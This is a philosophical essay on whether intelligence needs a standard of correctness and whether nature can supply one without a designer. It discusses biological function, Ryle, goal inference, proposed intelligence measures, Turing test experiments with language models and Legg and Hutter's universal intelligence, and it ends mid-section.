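# Does intelligence require a standard of correctness, and can such a standard exist without a designer?

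## What is a standard of correctness, and when is one arbitrary?

People usually call a performance intelligent when it succeeds at something that could have gone wrong, such as a diagnosis, a proof or a chess move. A standard of correctness is whatever distinguishes successes from mistakes in such performances. For the chess move, the standard comes from the rules and the aim of winning, both of which humans made. The source is less clear when a crow bends a wire to reach food, and even less clear when a computer program answers a question. Philosophers disagree over whether anything could count as intelligent without a standard, and over whether there could be a standard that no maker, user or god had set. The dispute draws on work in the philosophy of mind on how a thought can be false, and in the philosophy of biology on how an organ can be defective.

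### What a thing does, and what counts as doing it right

A regularity is what a thing does, always or for the most part. A standard determines what counts as failure. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise about equally reliably, but a heart that stops pumping has failed, while one that somehow pumped in silence would not have. A record of these effects would not show that difference. Burelli (2019), in *Norms from Nature*, considers a killer who shoots his victim in the heart. The heart no longer pumps, and it counts as broken because pumping is still its function. He contrasts a blinded animal, whose eyes still have the function of seeing, with a species that has lived in dark caves for so long that its leftover eyes have lost that function. Only the blinded animal's eyes malfunction, although neither animal can see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories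 of Mental Content* (2004) makes the general point that a thing can have the function of doing something without even having the disposition to do it.

Defining correct performance as the usual performance has odd consequences. Some philosophers of biology treat abnormal functioning as statistically atypical functioning. By that measure, an athlete's unusually strong heart would count as abnormal even though it works very well, and if an epidemic damaged most of the hearts in a population, damaged hearts would count as normal.

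Thoughts raise the same difficulty. Suppose that a mental state stands for whatever causes it. Joan sees a small fox and thinks that a cat is there. On this theory, because the fox caused the thought, it is part of what the thought stands for. Joan is therefore thinking "a cat or a small fox", and she is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which takes the problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, observes that anything we might count as an error stops being one simply because it occurred. A theory that mentions only what tends to cause what therefore cannot explain how a thought could be mistaken.

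A thermostat can behave regularly and still be wrong. Its owner sets the dial to 20 degrees, but the sensor has drifted, so all winter the thermostat switches the heating on at 17 and off at 18, compensating for the heat lost whenever a window is open. This behaviour is wrong because the dial is set to 20 and somebody put the dial there to stand for the temperature of the room.

On almost any view, a river has regularities but no standard of correctness. Most large rivers reach the sea, but it is not a mistake that the Okavango ends in a swamp in the Kalahari. In an interview for Web of Stories, the biologist Ernst Mayr used the word "teleomatic" for processes that reach an end point through universal laws alone, such as a dropped stone reaching the floor or red-hot iron cooling to room temperature.

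It is hard to say what the river lacks. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) reviews Ernest Nagel's proposal that a goal-directed process can reach its end by different routes and from different starting points, and that it keeps its course when something disturbs it. Water seems to meet both conditions, since it flows around a boulder and continues downhill. Nagel saw the same problem with a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, so he added a condition, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure, to exclude whatever follows from simple physical law. Even a clear test for goal-directedness would not be enough to give us a standard of correctness, because the thermostat with the drifting sensor would pass it while holding the room at the wrong temperature.

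### Judging a thing and giving somebody a reason

A standard can be used to evaluate something without giving anyone a duty. Calling a heart defective evaluates the heart, but does not by itself give the surgeon or the patient anything to do. The patient's reasons to have it repaired come from wanting to live. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who explain the mind by biological functions can accept this, because no claim about what anyone ought to do follows from a claim about function without a further premise. They therefore class functional norms as descriptive. Burelli calls the same norms "normative standards", but his examples support the view that they evaluate without creating duties. Hitler's heart was a good one if it pumped his blood well, whatever anybody wished for him, and a good assassin is good at killing people.

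Games are a less clear case. There is a reason to castle early in chess, just as there is a reason in etiquette to follow local customs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics* notes that such reasons seem to lack the claim on us that loyalty to a friend has. Howard and Laskowski (2023), in *Robust vs Formal Normativity II*, illustrate the contrast by comparing moving a pawn three spaces with driving drunk. Many philosophers call the weightier kind of norm "robust" or "authoritative", but Howard and Laskowski argue that the idea of authoritative norms is not useful enough to keep.

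The question about intelligence doesn't depend on that dispute. A blunder at chess is a blunder even if nobody had a good reason to be playing, and a fraud can be clever even though it is wrong. A mistake requires only a standard that separates correct performances from incorrect ones. A theory that locates such standards in nature therefore doesn't have to locate morality there too, so it has much less to explain.

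### Three complaints in the word "arbitrary"

Critics of a proposed standard often call it arbitrary, and they may mean any of three things:

- Somebody picked the standard at will and could as easily have picked another, as a child might rule that whoever sees a red car first has won.
- A rival standard fits the facts about the system equally well.
- The standard holds only because of somebody's interests, and would lapse if those interests changed.

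*Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) describes a soft-drink machine built in the United States to accept quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain internal state, and sometimes a worthless slug does too. The machine cannot distinguish quarters from the quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck those coins from the same stock. In the United States, accepting a balboa is an error. If the machine is moved to Panama, the balboa becomes the right coin and the American quarter becomes a kind of slug.

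The American owner did not choose quarters on a whim. Her customers carry them, her bank takes them, and a machine that accepted other coins would lose her money. But the standard is still arbitrary in two other senses. Rival standards would fit just as well, because the mechanism could equally be described as a "quarter detector", a "balboa detector" or a "quarter-or-slug detector". The standard also serves somebody's interests. Dennett and Haugeland hold that only the shared intentions of designers, builders, owners and users make the device a detector of quarters.

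A standard can also have a rival even when it doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Freshwater plankton change depth over the course of the day. The philosopher Larry Wright took the goal of this behaviour to be steady light and its function to be a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks the function is more likely to be something else that correlates with light, such as avoiding predators. Suppose that a lamp draws the plankton to a depth where fish are feeding. They have met the standard of following the light but not the standard of avoiding predators. Nobody picked either standard, and neither depends on what an onlooker wants, but the facts about plankton lend some support to both. A theory of biological function would have to determine which one counts.

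A standard is best called arbitrary when nothing about the system being judged favours it over the alternatives. A standard chosen at will need not be arbitrary in this sense, because the person may happen to choose one that suits the system. A standard that depends on interests need not be defective either, if the interests are the system's own. But if the facts about a system favour no standard over its rivals, a person who calls its performance a mistake is expressing their own preference.

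### Derived and original purposes

The drinks machine got its standard from people who had a use for it. A thing's purpose is derived if it comes from another agent's purposes for that thing, and original if it doesn't. Philosophers have mostly drawn this distinction for meaning, or "intentionality", the property of being about something. Dennett and Haugeland illustrate it with an encyclopedia, which contains information about thousands of things only because people designed it for their own use. A computer that holds the same text and answers typed questions is still a tool. On the familiar view, a chess computer's goal of beating its opponent is also derived. Dennett and Haugeland call this line of thought persuasive, but the approach they find most promising denies that thoughts differ from sentences and pictures in having original meaning.

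John Searle and Kenneth Sayre used the distinction to argue against the theory that the mind is a kind of computer. They said that symbols in a computer have only the meaning that programmers and users give them, so the symbols cannot explain how thoughts come to mean anything. Horst (2012), in *Symbols, Computation*, finds two claims in the word "derived". The first is that a thing gets its meaning from something else that already has that meaning, and whose having it helps cause the thing to have it too. The second is about what we are saying when we ascribe a meaning. Horst uses an example from Aristotle, in which fish is a healthy food only in the sense that eating it helps bodies to be healthy, so nobody could explain why the food is called healthy without mentioning bodies. Similarly, to say that a mark on paper means something may be to say something about the people who write and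 read it.

We can similarly ask where a thing's purpose came from, and whether the thing would still have that purpose if nobody interpreted it in any way. Answering one question doesn't settle the other. Suppose a laboratory assembles a bacterium from raw chemicals so that it will swim toward oxygen. Its purpose came from the laboratory, but the bacterium might go on succeeding or failing at staying alive long after everyone who knew of the project had died. A wild bacterium got its purposes, if it has any, from no agent. Yet some authors hold that people project goals onto living things, a position that Okasha takes seriously. If they are right, the wild bacterium has a goal only because somebody describes it as having one.

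The origin of a purpose shows less about it than Searle and Sayre supposed, and a purpose is not inferior merely because it came from something else. Searle and Sayre gave good grounds for thinking that speech, writing and the symbols in computers get their meaning from minds. As Horst points out, this does not show that nothing could get meaning in any other way. Daniel Dennett suggested that human purposes might themselves come from our genes. Horst doubts that genes can mean anything, but he grants the weaker point that once we allow that causes can pass meaning from one thing to another, we need a further reason to say that the series begins with human thoughts.

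### Two questions and five cases

Does intelligence require a standard of correctness, and can such a standard exist without a designer? These are separate questions, and their answers combine in four ways. A "designer" here is any agent whose intentions give a thing its purpose, such as a maker, a breeder, a company or a god.

The two questions allow four positions. If intelligence requires a standard of correctness and nature can supply one, an animal can be intelligent even though nobody made it for a purpose. If intelligence requires a standard and only designers can supply one, human beings either have a designer or are not intelligent. On the other two positions, intelligence is a capacity that can be defined without mentioning mistakes, as horsepower can. One of these accepts that natural standards exist, so a heart can be defective even though nobody designed it, but holds that they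 have no bearing on intelligence. The other holds that standards come only from designers, so whether something is a mistake always depends on somebody's intentions.

Five cases help to test these positions. The river is the control, because a definition of intelligence that includes rivers is probably wrong. The thermostat corrects its own deviations from a standard, but its owner chose that standard by setting the temperature.

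The third case is a bacterium. Mayr held that the goal of its movement is to reach an area of higher oxygen, and no one designed it to go there. Suppose it swims into water rich in both oxygen and poison. Whether it has made a mistake depends on whether past natural selection, or what the bacterium does now to keep itself alive, can set a standard.

A pocket calculator that shows 54 for 7 × 8 is wrong by the standard of arithmetic, which nobody picked at will. Its circuits pass voltages along regardless of what the digits mean. Horst warns against inferring that the digits mean nothing, since calling a computer "formal" describes how it manipulates symbols and leaves open whether they have meanings. People gave the calculator the job of doing arithmetic, so whether arithmetic is the standard for it apparently depends on their interests, even though the truths of arithmetic do not.

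The last case is a language model, a program that produces text one fragment at a time. Engineers train it by gradually adjusting billions of numbers inside the program so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment in an enormous collection of writing. They then adjust the numbers further to make it more likely to give answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly. Suppose the model answers a question with a popular falsehood. The answer may be a successful prediction of what people write, but it is a mistake to a user who wanted the truth, and a rater who believed the falsehood would have scored it well. The company chose the training and the user chose the question, but neither choice shows which of these standards, if any, is the model's own.

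## Can anything be intelligent if nothing counts as a mistake?

One argument that intelligence needs a standard of correctness starts from ordinary usage. To call somebody clever, careful or shrewd is to say that they do something well, and nobody can do well at something that cannot be done badly. Most formal definitions also leave room for failure. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) collects five established definitions, including Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's, based on the ability to achieve goals, François Chollet's, based on how efficiently a learner acquires new skills, and David Wechsler's, based partly on the capacity to deal effectively with one's environment. Usage is weak evidence on its own, though, because scientists often drop part of a word's everyday meaning. The argument also needs an account of what would go wrong without a standard.

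### Satisfying a standard and applying one

In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle (1949) argued that meeting certain criteria is part of intelligence but not enough for it. People who know how to play chess, tell jokes or fish tend to do these things well, so their performances meet such criteria. But a well-regulated clock also keeps good time, and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks without a fault, yet we call neither intelligent. An intelligent performer also applies the criteria. She is ready to notice and correct her lapses, repeats and improves on what worked, and learns from other people's examples.

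Ryle argued that people can apply a criterion without consulting a rule before they act. He called the opposing view the intellectualist legend and argued that it leads to an infinite regress. Considering a rule is itself something that people do intelligently or stupidly. A man about to rescue a swimmer would be stupid to consider a cooking recipe, for example. If every intelligent act required an earlier intelligent act of choosing the right rule, that choice would require an earlier one, and nobody could ever begin. On Ryle's account, people can also apply standards that they cannot state. A wit can tell good jokes from bad ones without having a rule for either, and people were detecting fallacies before Aristotle wrote down the rules of reasoning.

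A single performance doesn't show whether the performer applied a criterion. Ryle describes two boys who give the same correct answer to a multiplication problem, one by rote while thinking about cricket and the other by working it out. He also describes a drunkard at a chessboard who happens to make the one move that upsets his opponent's plan. The spectators put this down to luck if most of his other moves break the rules, if he would be unlikely to repeat the move in the same position, and if he could not explain what it was for. By contrast, a soldier who hits the bull's-eye by skill can get close to it again when the wind strengthens or the target moves. The evidence for intelligence therefore includes how well the performer would have done in other circumstances.

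Ryle used the same idea to separate intelligence from habit. In a mere habit, each performance copies the ones before it, whereas in an intelligent practice, earlier performances change later ones. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark tests his footing and tends not to repeat a slip, so he learns to walk there as he goes. A thermostat falls somewhere between the mountaineer and the clock. It detects and corrects departures from its setting, but it never gets better at this and cannot detect that its sensor has drifted.

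If Ryle is right, the standard must affect how the performer works, not just exist in an onlooker's mind, since otherwise the performer would have nothing to correct. Most of his examples come from schools, armies and games, where a teacher or a rule book supplied the standard. The mountaineer is a partial exception, because a fall would be a failure for him even if nobody had taught him to climb.

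### Why a rock would never fail

People plainly differ in ability from rocks and from one another, so success can't be whatever happens. If we had no standard and counted whatever a thing did as success, everything would always succeed. A rock would succeed at lying where it lies, and a chess player who lost in twelve moves would succeed at losing in exactly that way. She would be no better at anything than the rock, and her opponent would be no better than she is.

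Computer scientists meet a version of this problem when they try to infer a system's goal from its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying to collect numerical rewards, and a reward function determines how many points each action earns. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a function that awards zero points for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because no other action would have earned more. They add that we could credit a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, with the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock with the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock. We could also write a reward function that gives a system one point for doing exactly what it does and nothing for doing anything else, so that it always earns the maximum.

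One way to penalise such tricks comes from *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, a forum post about what it takes to describe something as pursuing a goal. It proposes counting the bits needed to pick out a system's actual behaviour from all the behaviours that would satisfy the goal equally well. Suppose that a device answers a thousand yes-or-no questions. The zero function is very short, but it fits every possible series of answers, so we need a further 1,000 bits to specify which series the device gave. The made-to-order function fits only the actual series, but it has to contain all 1,000 answers. If the device was in fact sorting even numbers from odd ones, a rule for doing that is short and leaves almost nothing to add, so it needs far fewer bits in total than either of the other two.

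The example also weakens Abel and colleagues' conclusion that whether a system is meaningfully goal-directed depends on a reference point "whose choice is arbitrary". The rock shows that we need some further principle to exclude silly goals, but not that all such principles are equally good, and Abel and colleagues leave open which ones are defensible. A short description is not enough for a standard of correctness either, since "flow downhill" is a short and accurate description of what a river does, and a river makes no mistakes.

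### Intelligence as a capacity, like horsepower

An engineer can measure an engine's power without deciding where the cart ought to go, and an engine that drags the cart into a ditch is no weaker for having done so. Perhaps intelligence is a capacity of this kind. A proposal from 2026 defines a quantity called intelligence density, which is meant to apply to any physical system and makes no reference to correctness:

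I = log₂ N / C

Here C is the length in bits of a complete description of the system, including any data it stores, and N is the number of independent outputs it can produce. Two outputs are independent if knowing one barely helps to produce the other. More exactly, the shortest program that prints the first output gets hardly any shorter if it can read the second.

The multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries. Each product fits into 7 bits, so C is about 700 bits. The base-2 logarithm of 100 is about 6.6, and dividing it by C gives a density of about 0.01. A stored table for all numbers up to 99 has 10,000 entries. Its density is below 0.0001 because storage grows much faster than the logarithm of the number of answers.

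Long multiplication, as taught in school, needs the small table and roughly 100 more bits of rules for carrying and handling digits, about 800 bits in total. There are 10²ⁿ pairs of n-digit numbers, so the density is about 6.6n/800. This is 0.008 for single digits, slightly less than the density of the stored table, 0.017 for two-digit numbers, and 8.3 for thousand-digit numbers. The density has no upper limit, because the rules stay the same length however long the numbers become. Intermediate results have to be stored somewhere, but the proposal treats the paper a person writes them on as outside the system.

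According to the proposal, a system knows a domain if its density grows without limit in this way. If its description has to grow with the number of its answers, it has only memorised them. This captures part of the difference between Ryle's two boys, who give identical answers. It also offers a reply to the argument about the rock. A rock has almost no independent outputs, so its density is close to zero, and we can rank it below a chess program without asking whether either has succeeded at anything.

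Leaving out correctness has some appeal. A program that performs long multiplication perfectly and then adds one to the result gets every answer wrong, but it has nearly everything multiplication requires, and a programmer could fix it by deleting a line. The proposal classes such a program as a powerful but badly calibrated generaliser, which seems fair. People make the same allowance for one another. A crank who derives an intricate theory of history from a false premise may well be more intelligent than someone who repeats true sentences from a textbook.

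### A program that only copies

A program that reads two numbers and prints them unchanged has every property that raises the formula's value. Its rule is to copy a digit, move along and stop at the end, so its description is short and stays the same length however long the numbers are. It has as many outputs as there are pairs of numbers, and they are independent, since knowing one pair of long random numbers doesn't help produce another. The table below uses illustrative figures of 50 bits for the copying rule and 10 bits for the extra step of adding one.

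| System | C, in bits | Density for 1-digit pairs | Density for 1,000-digit pairs | Is the answer the product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored table of single-digit products | 700 | 0.01 | cannot answer | yes, within its range |
| Long multiplication | 800 | 0.008 | 8.3 | yes |
| Long multiplication, then add one | 810 | 0.008 | 8.2 | never |
| Copying both numbers | 50 | 0.13 | 133 | almost never |

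The copying program is sixteen times as dense as the multiplication program. A longer description of the copying program would change that ratio, but the program's density would still grow without limit, so it meets the formal definition of knowing its domain.

The proposal sets some conditions meant to exclude systems that only appear intelligent. A pseudo-random number generator, which produces a random-looking series by a fixed rule, fails the test of independence because each output determines the next. A truly random source passes, so the proposal then relies on correctness to decide whether the source's output is directed at anything. The copying program also passes, because the test compares outputs only with one another.

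A second measure in the proposal, called contextuality, comes closer to measuring how an answer relates to its question. It is the inverse of the length of the shortest program that produces an output when given its context, so it is high when the context makes the output easy to work out. An output that copies its context scores highest. The program that multiplies and then adds one also scores well, because a short rule leads from each question to its wrong answer. The same is true of any system that follows a short rule, since that rule predicts its outputs from its inputs. Like the rock, every program has a perfect record if the standard is whatever function it happens to compute.

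A defender might accept the result and say that the copying program knows how to copy. This would be consistent, since under the proposal a bare addition routine already knows addition. But the same reasoning extends to things that nobody would credit with knowledge. Suppose that two prisoners tap messages to each other through a wall. The wall reproduces each pattern of taps on the other side, and it can do so for an unlimited variety of patterns. A complete description of the wall would be enormous, but the argument for unlimited density requires only that the description be finite. Under the proposal, walls have a density near zero because the motion of their molecules supposedly yields no independent outputs in response to different inputs. That holds only if the taps don't count as outputs.

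In *An Unconventional Look at AI*, Salay gives another reason not to equate intelligence with an endless supply of new responses. She denies that calculators, toasters and cranes are intelligent, because they do only what their design permits, but she doesn't consider novelty a reliable sign of intelligence either. Viruses mutate when their hosts become resistant, and cockroaches change their food when it runs short, but she regards these as ready-made strategies that are new only from the point of view of the species. Her criterion is whether an individual itself develops a response to a situation it has met, a test that long multiplication would fail however many digits it could handle.

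### How the standard gets back in

The 2026 proposal's second description of knowing is that a system knows a domain if one finite mechanism produces correct outputs over an unlimited range of inputs. This isn't equivalent to unlimited density, because the copying program and the program that adds one both have unlimited density, but neither knows multiplication in this second sense. The second description is much closer to what people mean by knowing how to multiply, and it requires outputs to be correct.

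The proposal always defines correctness relative to a domain. For example, one plus one equals zero in arithmetic that has only the numbers 0 and 1, but not in ordinary arithmetic. Where a domain has no mathematical structure to settle what is correct, as in conversation or translation, the proposal relies on an evaluator. But it defines a task over a domain as a pairing of inputs with correct outputs, so specifying the task already determines what counts as a mistake. The standard of correctness is therefore no longer in the formula for density, but the proposal still depends on it through the choice of domain.

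The level of description matters less. If an engineer stores each number in a neural network in 32 bits instead of 16, C doubles and the density halves, but a density that grew without limit still does. Whether outputs count as independent can also depend on who is judging. A poet may count "a lovely dog" and "an adorable dog" as two outputs, even though they are nearly identical by the measure compression software uses. According to the proposal, such disagreements change the density's value but not its pattern of growth, which seems right for long multiplication. The wall is a harder case because the choice of what to count as an output determines whether its density is near zero or unlimited.

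A defender can still argue that intelligence density is a better concept than the everyday one. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) uses the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's method for judging such claims. Carnap held that a scientific replacement for an everyday concept is satisfactory or unsatisfactory rather than true or false. It should be exact, simple and fruitful, and it should apply in most of the cases where people used the old concept. Zoologists did well to stop counting whales as fish, because the narrower concept supported more discoveries and still covered most of the animals people had called fish. By contrast, defining intelligence as the time somebody takes to run 100 metres would be exact but useless. Intelligence density is exact enough, and it may prove fruitful as a measure of how far a system generalises. But it ranks a copying program above one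 that multiplies, which is a large departure from the old concept, and it has not yet produced results that justify that departure.

A forecast can be checked against what happened, whatever anyone prefers, so prediction looks like another way to avoid choosing a standard. Chen reviews six kinds of definition and finds those based on predictive ability powerful but incomplete, because they do not explain how a prediction leads to useful behaviour. He therefore adds the ability to benefit from one's predictions. Both parts of his definition allow for mistakes. However, somebody or something must still have made forecasting the system's task, and the second part raises the question of whose benefit counts.

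### Taking the standard from examples

A different proposal keeps the standard but has no final goal. It defines intelligence as acting in new situations the same way as in examples of the right thing to do, much as a common-law judge decides a new case by following precedents. Given a record of right actions, the proposal sets the probability that a possible continuation is right equal to the probability that it comes next, as calculated by Solomonoff induction. This ideal method of prediction considers every program that could have produced the record and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry it out exactly, but it gives the definition a precise meaning.

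This picture is attractive for skills that nobody can reduce to a formula, such as tact or Ryle's example of wit. But it still needs a standard, because somebody or something must already have picked out the examples as right. A child who learns from a misprinted table that 7 × 8 is 54 may conclude that 70 × 8 is 540. She has intelligently done the same thing in a new case, but her answer is wrong. A language model makes the same kind of mistake when it repeats a popular falsehood from its training text.

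It can also be unclear what counts as doing the same thing. In a puzzle from Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell's work on analogy, "abc" changes to "abd", and the task is to change "ijk" in the same way. Most people answer "ijl", replacing the last letter with its successor. But "ijd" also follows the example, if the rule is to replace the last letter with "d". A preference for shorter programs may favour one of these answers, but then simplicity is itself a standard.

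For living things, the proposal's examples come from ancestry. Every organism alive today descends from ancestors that all survived long enough to reproduce, so its inheritance contains no record of starving to death in a dark room. But survival doesn't filter out traits that do no fatal harm, such as the thumping of hearts, so a record of what survivors did doesn't separate what helped them from what merely came along with it.

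### Some standard, but no particular one

These attempts suggest that every intelligent performance could have gone wrong by some standard, but not that the standard is the same for all of them. This is a weaker claim than definitions in terms of goals usually make. Similarly, a good player must be good at some game, but good players needn't all play the same one. A comedian, a navigator and a thief may all be clever without having a goal in common.

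The rock example shows that "some standard" can't mean any standard at all. A performer can't fail a standard that permits everything, or one written afterwards to match what the performer did. Ryle's questions about luck avoid the second problem because they concern shots the soldier has not yet fired. If we fix the standard first and then change the wind, he can miss the target.

Researchers can measure how far a system pursues a goal without assuming a particular goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott and Fox, 2024) defines a measure relative to a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. Researchers can apply it to one known function or to a whole class of candidates. Roughly, it measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues the function than by supposing that it acts at random. A function that values every outcome equally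 scores zero because it doesn't help predict behaviour.

This method allows the weaker claim, but it can't supply the standard by itself. For the thermostat with the drifted sensor, the goal that best predicts its behaviour is to keep the room between 17 and 18 degrees, and by that goal it never makes a mistake. If we always choose the goal that fits best, we will tend to reclassify a system's regular errors as successes at something else. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, concluding that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively and that attempts to measure it show only how well a formal model fits the system. Even without going that far, we need some reason apart from present behaviour to say that the thermostat should hold the room at the 20 degrees on its dial. Its owner provides that reason, but where there is no owner, it would have to come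 from the system's history, its own needs or whoever is describing it.

The weaker claim also provides no way to rank things judged by different standards. If a honeybee finds its way home well by one standard and a chess program plays well by another, both may be intelligent, but that doesn't make either more intelligent than the other. Ranking them requires a standard that applies to both, or a way of combining many standards into a single score.

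## Can intelligence be measured without taking people as the yardstick?

The familiar scales of intelligence are all based on people, so they are little help in ranking a honeybee against a chess program. Psychologists score people against other people, and the best-known test for machines is whether they can pass for human. The main attempt to measure intelligence without using people as the standard bases its scale on the mathematics of computation.

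### Scoring a person against a population

The French psychologist Alfred Binet devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905. It had 30 short tasks, such as counting coins and comparing weights, and Binet compared each child's result with those of other children of the same age. William Stern later divided the child's "mental age" by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who did as well as a typical twelve-year-old had an intelligence quotient (IQ) of 120. As Legg and Hutter (2007) explain in *Universal Intelligence*, psychologists have since abandoned mental age, which never made sense for adults. Modern tests place each person on a bell curve with an average of 100. In the United States the standard deviation is usually 15, so somebody with a score of 130 did better than about 98% of the comparison group.

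Psychologists call such tests norm-referenced. A score shows how a person ranks in a population, but not how much the person can do. If everyone improved at the puzzles by the same amount and the publisher recalculated the norms, the average score would still be 100. A person's score also depends on which population is used. Lewis Terman had to revise Binet's test for use in the United States because the age norms for French children fitted American children badly.

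The population provides the scale, but it doesn't determine every correct answer. A child who miscounts the coins is wrong even if most of her class miscounted them too. The scores are also useful because they are stable and predict academic performance well. But they are hard to extend to machines, because some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and an unchanged machine's rank would fall whenever somebody built a better one.

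### Passing for an ordinary person

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then tries to decide which is the person. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell them apart. Turing meant this to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

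The Turing test uses human performance as the target as well as the scale, so a machine can fail by being too good. Turing expected that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes to pass as human. People can fail for the same reason. Legg and Hutter mention a contest in which a judge took a human for a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

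Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, argues that the Turing test has always been a test for normal rather than excellent behaviour. By "normal" he means statistically average, so he thinks the verdict has to combine the decisions of many judges. His example in *From human intelligence to artificial smartness* is spelling. Correct spelling is an ideal, but even the best speller sometimes makes a mistake, and judges in earlier Turing tests used spelling mistakes to pick out the humans. Perfect spelling therefore counts against a machine in the test, even though it is correct. Kabbach predicted that language models were unlikely to pass, since few companies want a product that makes mistakes, but he allowed that somebody could train a model to make the mistakes that ordinary people make.

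Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego got a similar effect just by giving a model instructions. Dolan (2026) describes their experiments in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. For the first two, the researchers randomly assigned 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online recruitment platform to be judges or human players. Each judge used a split screen to chat with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes. Some models received only a brief instruction that they were taking part in a Turing test. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used its slang.

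Judges took GPT-4.5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, for the human 73% of the time with the persona and 36% without it. For Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, the figures were 56% and 38%. Judges took ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time. In a later, longer version with 205 new participants and fifteen minutes of conversation, judges took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time.

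If the judges had been unable to tell people from programs, each program would have scored about 50%. GPT-4.5's score of 73% means that they could often tell it from the person but drew the wrong conclusion, because it matched their idea of a person better than the real people did. LLaMa's 56%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the humans' own results, was arguably the better imitation. Kabbach had pointed out a related problem: human players also try to seem normal to the judge, so the test measures how well everybody conforms to an ideal of ordinary behaviour.

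The effect of the persona is good evidence that the game doesn't measure general ability. The instructions taught GPT-4.5 no mathematics or history, yet they doubled its score. Judges tended to pick as human the player who made small typing errors or seemed not to know about some topic. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says of the test, "increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness". Playing a character is also an ability, but the researchers had worked out which character to play. An intelligent alien who had never heard slang would probably lose to GPT-4.5.

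### A score across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to people, flies and computer programs alike. They define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula adds up an agent's results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

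- π is the agent's policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward the agent might receive next.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect to collect in that environment.
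- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The program has to run on a particular "reference machine", which can be any universal computer, meaning one that can carry out any computation if given the right program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of program length halves it, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

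In one of their example games, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count and changes its guesses can do better. The sum includes both kinds of coins and countless other games, so agents that learn tend to score higher.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score on Legg and Hutter's measure. It can only play chess, which has little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked well, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses. On a test of how closely something resembles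 a person, no program could outscore people.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore call the measure "non-anthropocentric". They also acknowledge that it is hard to turn into a practical test. No program can calculate K for every environment, so researchers can only approximate an agent's score. But a definition can be sound even if nobody can apply it exactly. The more serious difficulty is that the formula still requires somebody to make two choices.

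### What counts as a reward?

The formula assumes that an agent should try to get as much reward as possible, though it seems to favour no particular goal because it includes every computable way of giving out rewards. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) consider an agent that does the opposite. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, gets the highest possible score by definition. If we change it to seek as little reward as possible, it gets the lowest possible score, below an agent that acts at random. Yet it needs just as much foresight, since avoiding all reward is as hard as collecting it. Like the program that multiplies correctly and then adds one, it has nearly everything that success requires.

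The designer of an artificial game decides what earns a reward, but elsewhere somebody has to work out what the reward is. Legg and Hutter concede that the universe has no built-in rewards for particular agents, and that a reward is an interpretation of the state of the world. In people this interpretation happens internally, as when touching something hot causes pain. But if agents could interpret the world however they liked, the perfect agent would always give itself the maximum reward. Legg and Hutter therefore make the reward part of the environment, where the agent can't alter it directly.

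This makes the mathematics work, but it doesn't give us a way to test an animal. A researcher who rewards a cat with food for solving a puzzle may learn little about its intelligence if it isn't hungry. Legg and Hutter also mention that researchers who use rewards can't easily distinguish an animal that fails to solve a task from one that never learned what the task was.

Which agent does better can also depend on how long we measure them. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a cautious agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round and sticks to it. An exploring agent earns only 0.2 per round for 80 rounds, but then finds a way to earn 1.0. The cautious agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the exploring agent leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Legg and Hutter avoid setting one trade-off between early and late rewards for all environments by capping the total reward in each, so that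 each environment has its own trade-off. The overall comparison then depends on how much weight each environment gets, which in turn depends on the reference machine.

### Which programs are short?

In each of two simple games, a light shows red or green and the agent presses a red or a green button. The matching game rewards pressing the colour shown, and the opposites game rewards pressing the other colour. A "matcher" always presses the colour shown, and a "contrarian" always presses the other one. Perfect play scores a total of 1 and constant failure scores 0.

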